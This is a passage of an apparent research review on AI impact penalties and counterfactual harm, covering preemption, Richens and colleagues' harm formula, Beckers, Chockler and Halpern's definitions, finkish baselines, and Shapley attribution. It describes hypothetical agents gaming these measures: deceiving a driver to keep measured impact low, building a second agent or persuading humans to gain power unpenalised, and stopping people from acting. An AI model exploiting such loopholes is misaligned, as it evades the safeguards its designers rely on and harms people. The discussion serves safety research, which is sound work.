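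Turner's account makes impact depend on what people want. A third commenter pointed out that an AI would then need a detailed understanding of human values to work out its impact. Without that understanding, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. And if we could provide it, it's unclear what an impact measure would add. Someone else replied that values need to be more accurate when they serve as an AI's goal than when they're used to measure impact. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with all its power might cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary rewards might still be good enough to detect one. Turner agreed and added that the approach he found most promising wouldn't need to learn human values.

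The success of random auxiliary rewards supports this reply, at least in small rooms. But those rewards measure what the agent can achieve, which works only if the agent's options shrink when people's do. If an AI in an underground data centre with its own power supply caused a hurricane a thousand miles away, its options might hardly change, and the penalty could be as small as for a passing cloud.

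Measuring people's options directly would detect the hurricane, but the measure would have to use either what people can really achieve or what they *believe* they can achieve. If it uses beliefs, an AI can keep its impact low by deceiving people. In Turner's example, a driver is about to go over a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. The AI distracts them because their estimate of what they can achieve would otherwise fall sharply. If the measure uses what people can really achieve, there must be a fact about whether they can achieve each thing they want, and the commenter who raised this problem notes that some people want to make ghosts happy.

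## What if the harm would have happened anyway?

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with equally good aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

The example comes from Lewis, and Halpern and Pass use it to show the flaw in the simplest counterfactual account of causation, on which A causes B if B would not have happened but for A. This "but-for" test fails in cases of *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. A penalty with a do-nothing baseline relies on the same test, because it covers only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the agent's action.

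### The child and the vase

Suppose an agent knocks over a vase while taking a shortcut, but a running child would have knocked it over one step later, so the vase soon breaks in the do-nothing baseline too. Let the only source of value be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, and let γ be 0.9. An inaction rollout is then worth 0.1 from the baseline and 0 from the actual state, so the penalty is 0.1. Without the child, the penalty would have been 1.

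This is reasonable if the designer cares only about how the room turns out, since the owner loses the vase either way. But it makes the agent's caution depend on its predictions about other people. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the child will hit the vase, its expected penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and one time in ten it will break a vase that would have survived.

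Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause deals with preemption by letting us hold other true facts fixed. One such fact is that Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would be whole, so her throw was a cause. We can't use this test to show that Billy's throw was a cause, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, which is false. For the vase, we can hold fixed that the child never touched it. The vase is then whole in the baseline, so the agent gets the full penalty.

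*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) proposes a different test, which replaces the cause with a no-op and checks whether another action has become the cause. If so, the test replaces that action too, and continues until no cause remains. Here it would replace the agent's action and then the child's, and the vase would survive. But this compares the outcome with a world where neither of them acts, which is not what would have happened if the agent alone had done nothing.

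### Two treatments with the same survival rate

On the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that a machine-learning system can use. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = the sum, over all outcomes y*, of P(y* under the default action, given a, x and y) · max(U(default, x, y*) − U(a, x, y), 0),

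where U is how much the affected person values the result. Pearl's three-step procedure gives the probabilities. An outcome y* adds to the harm only if the person would have been better off with it. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

The default action is the baseline, and it doesn't have to be doing nothing. To measure the harm a medicine does, we might compare it with a placebo. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy.

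Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming that a bad reaction to treatment 2 is unrelated to whether the patient would have recovered untreated.

| Treatment | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Die, but would have lived untreated |
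|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Doctors prefer treatment 1. But the *average treatment effect*, the difference a treatment makes to the average outcome, is 30 extra survivors for both treatments. It doesn't reveal the harm because it equals benefit minus harm, and 30 − 0 is the same as 40 − 10.

Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent should avoid harm. If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The subtracted term has the same form as an impact penalty, but it measures the loss to a particular person instead of the distance between two states, so the designer has to know what that person values.

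In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, though it could be far higher or lower. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her $80 back. An assistant averse to variance never makes the trade, because her return would still vary with the market. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead. An assistant sufficiently averse to *harm* makes the trade, because it compares her return with what the untouched investment would have paid in the same market, and the trade always leaves her $10 better off.

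Richens and colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption about people's preferences, no objective based only on circumstances, actions and actual outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For any such objective, a change in how outcomes come about could lead the agent to pick a more harmful action with no gain in expected utility.

Treatment 2 would harm nobody if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, but it would harm 20 in every 100 if it killed only patients who would have lived. The survival rate is 80 per cent in both cases, so an ordinary trial wouldn't show which is true. The formula therefore needs a causal model of how each patient would have responded, and a wrong model gives the wrong amount of harm.

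The difference can matter in practice when a suitable model is available. Richens and colleagues modelled the effects of the drug aripiprazole using data from clinical trials. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

If the default is to leave the vase alone, the basic formula assigns almost no harm in the child case, because the owner would have lost the vase anyway. For such cases, Richens and colleagues have a second version that counts only effects along selected causal paths. If we leave out the path from the agent's action to the child's behaviour, the child stays away from the vase in the comparison, and the agent is counted as having done the full harm.

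### A default outcome instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, which lets the modeller adjust the result. They replace the default action with a default *utility*, the level of well-being with which we compare the actual outcome. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

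- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition uses "caused" in a sense that lets us hold other facts fixed, so it covers preemption, where a second cause would have produced the same harm if the first had not. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

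The default utility is meant to separate harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so he isn't below the default. A waiter who gets no tip is below it in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects to tip.

In a harder case, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car in its path, and Bob, the driver, is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Under the definition, the swerve is still harm, because if we hold fixed that the two cars don't collide, Bob would have been unhurt without it. Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not really have led to something worse. The swerve isn't strict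 harm if the only alternative was to carry on. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, the swerve did strictly harm him.

This distinction matters when an agent tries to minimise a numerical measure of harm. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes the lower of the default and the utility of the better outcome, subtracts the actual utility, and uses the largest result. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1 and is also the default, hitting the fence is worth 0.5, and the collision is worth 0. The harm from swerving is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the car carries on, the best alternative is the fence, so the harm is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. An agent that minimised this number would have no reason to prefer the fence. Counting only strict harm gives it one, because swerving then has a harm of 0. This also handles the vase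 case correctly, since breaking the vase is still strict harm if the child would have broken it anyway.

Richens and colleagues object that causing a bad outcome isn't enough for harm. In their example, an officer stands on a riverbank while a soldier is drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Holding a fact fixed gives the wrong answer here, although it gives the right one about the vase. Strict harm doesn't help, because the real alternative was just as bad.

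The two groups also disagree about the medical example. On the analysis by Beckers and colleagues, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, because it leaves 20 in every 100 to die and treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them. Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, which includes everyone it kills, even those the disease would have killed. Beckers and colleagues think we should compare all the options at once, rather than each one with no treatment. That may suit a doctor, who has a duty to choose well. In an impact penalty, it would bring back much of what designers hoped to avoid, because it would penalise the agent for some of the good it failed to do.

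### Harm that goes round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against definitions of this kind in *Counterfactual Harm*, describing a problem that arises with three or more options. They imagine patients with tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest |
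| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half the patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the rest |

At least half the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had never treated them.

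The circle arises because the comparison counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and because the default changes after each switch. The formula used by Richens and colleagues avoids the circle as long as the default stays the same, because each option then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which also prevents circles and doesn't require guessing how the same patient would have fared under two treatments. But comparing expected utilities can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2 in the earlier example.

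Other recent work applies these definitions to AI systems. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm at each step of a sequence of decisions. It estimates the share of individuals who would have done better with one action even though another is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that observers can approximately infer from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause, compared with a default.

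### Wires that go live when touched

The child would have reached the vase whatever we supposed about the agent. In other cases, the change we suppose would itself cause the event that determines whether the harm happens.

Philosophers know this problem from the study of *dispositions*, such as fragility. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* sets out a simple analysis, on which something is fragile at a given time if and only if it would break if it were struck then. C. B. Martin's counterexample involves a dead wire connected to a machine he called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. "If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is therefore true, even though the wire is dead. A machine that worked the other way round would make a live wire go dead on contact, so the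 analysis fails in both directions.

Dispositions like these are called *finkish*. They illustrate the *conditional fallacy*, which Robert Shope named in 1978. We commit it when we define what a thing is like by what would happen under some condition, and overlook that the condition would change the thing.

According to *Minkish dispositions*, Lewis thought Martin had decisively refuted the simple analysis. Under Lewis's replacement, in *Finkish Dispositions*, a thing has a disposition roughly if it would respond to the test while keeping its present internal properties. A dead wire does not meet this condition, because it would not conduct if it stayed dead. *Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's more complicated analysis also fails.

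"If the agent had done nothing" can be finkish too, although none of these philosophers discusses impact penalties. For example, a warehouse might have an alarm that floods an aisle with foam whenever its robot stands still. The robot keeps moving, so the alarm never goes off. But the stepwise baseline replaces the robot's latest action with a no-op, which sets off the alarm. The foam ruins the aisle's stock in every baseline, so the robot incurs no penalty if it ruins that stock.

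If the robot installed the alarm itself, an inaction baseline that branched off before the installation would contain no alarm. That baseline wouldn't help if the warehouse's owner had installed the alarm before the robot started. The designer could follow Lewis and keep the alarm switched off during the imagined no-op, but only after finding out that the alarm exists.

### Power that belongs to a second agent

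Attainable utility also depends on a conditional, which is how much of a certain reward an agent could collect *if it tried* to maximise that reward, though it usually never tries. The conditional is only about that agent, so the penalty misses power gained by an independent second agent it has built, as Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020.

Naiff and Goel call a measure *indexical* if it depends on what one particular agent can do. They point out that the problem is more general than the second agent, since the first agent could also persuade a human to do what it wants. A second agent can't cancel penalties for losing options, but even these penalties get weaker as the first agent gains power, because a very powerful agent can do a lot of damage and still keep its own options open.

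The second agent resembles the electro-fink in that a conditional about the first agent, like one about the wire, can be true but misleading. But the electro-fink changes the wire, while the second agent can leave the first agent unchanged, so Lewis's solution of holding internal properties fixed would not help.

In an online discussion of Armstrong's result, one researcher argued that the second agent would keep acting during an inaction rollout, so the penalty for creating it would include its impact. This works only if that impact changes what the first agent can achieve, because an indexical measure records nothing else. A designer could also count the second agent's abilities, but would need a rule for who counts as a second agent, and it would be hard to decide whether a human the first agent has persuaded should count.

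Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-grained penalty doesn't have this gap, because it compares features of the world regardless of who changed them. Naiff and Goel add that more power would still make it easier for an agent to have a large impact under that penalty. They don't offer a solution for indexical measures in their review.

### Should other people's reactions count?

People who don't work for an agent also react to it. Suppose an agent moves a vase to the left, where a man called Hugh can reach it, and Hugh decides to break it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would still be whole, so an inaction baseline counts the breakage as the agent's impact. The agent therefore has a reason to stop Hugh from doing as he likes. Researchers call this *clinginess*. Unlike interference with the sushi, it can happen even when the baseline is accurate, as it is here, because Hugh wouldn't have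 broken the vase without the agent's help.

One proposed fix compares the actual world with one where the agent does nothing and Hugh still acts as he actually did. But Hugh can't break a vase that is out of reach, so it survives in the comparison world too, and the agent still gets the penalty.

The designer could instead leave people's decisions out of the penalty, but then the agent could avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. The researcher who proposed these comparisons suspected that the trade-off might be fundamental. We want the penalty to count a vase that someone breaks because the agent forced them to at gunpoint, but not one that a person decides to break after the agent does something ordinary. The but-for test can't separate these cases, because in both the vase would have survived without the agent. Any rule that separates them probably needs a judgement about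 which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Another researcher was less worried about counting people's reactions, because preventing people from acting is itself a large effect. The penalty might therefore also discourage the agent from preventing them, and lead it to avoid influencing people unduly.

### A thousand robots and one river

A penalty can restrain agents individually and still fail to restrain them as a group. Suppose a thousand robots can each save 2 points of effort by emptying waste into a river. If at least 500 do so, the fish die, which is a loss of 3,000 points. If all the robots empty their waste, each can correctly work out that the fish would have died without its contribution. The fish are dead in every robot's do-nothing baseline, so no robot incurs a penalty.

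Each robot's waste is a backup for the others'. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of cause that can treat several events together as one cause. Under it, any 501 of the robots jointly caused the deaths, because without their waste only 499 robots would have polluted the river. Each robot is therefore part of a cause, but this doesn't determine how large its penalty should be.

In other cases, the differences that individuals make add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose a charity project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and Alice and Bob give $1,000 each. The project would have failed if either of them had not donated, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30.

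The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the total exactly among the participants. Each participant's share is the average difference they make when they join, taken over every possible order of joining one at a time. Alice and Bob get 7.5 units each. A robot makes a difference only if it is the 500th to join, which happens in one order out of a thousand, so its share of the loss is 3 points. That is more than the 2 points it saves, so it does better to stop when all the others are polluting the river.

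To calculate these shares, a designer needs to know what would have happened with every possible group of participants, and the number of groups doubles with each added participant. If one company owns all the robots, it could use a simpler method and compare the river as it is now with how it would have been if none of the robots had acted. That is harder when the robots belong to different companies that don't share their plans.

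The Shapley value also gives the child half the blame for the broken vase, which is odd because the child never touched it. The agent and the child were each enough to break the vase, so whichever joined first would make the whole difference, and the two split the blame equally.
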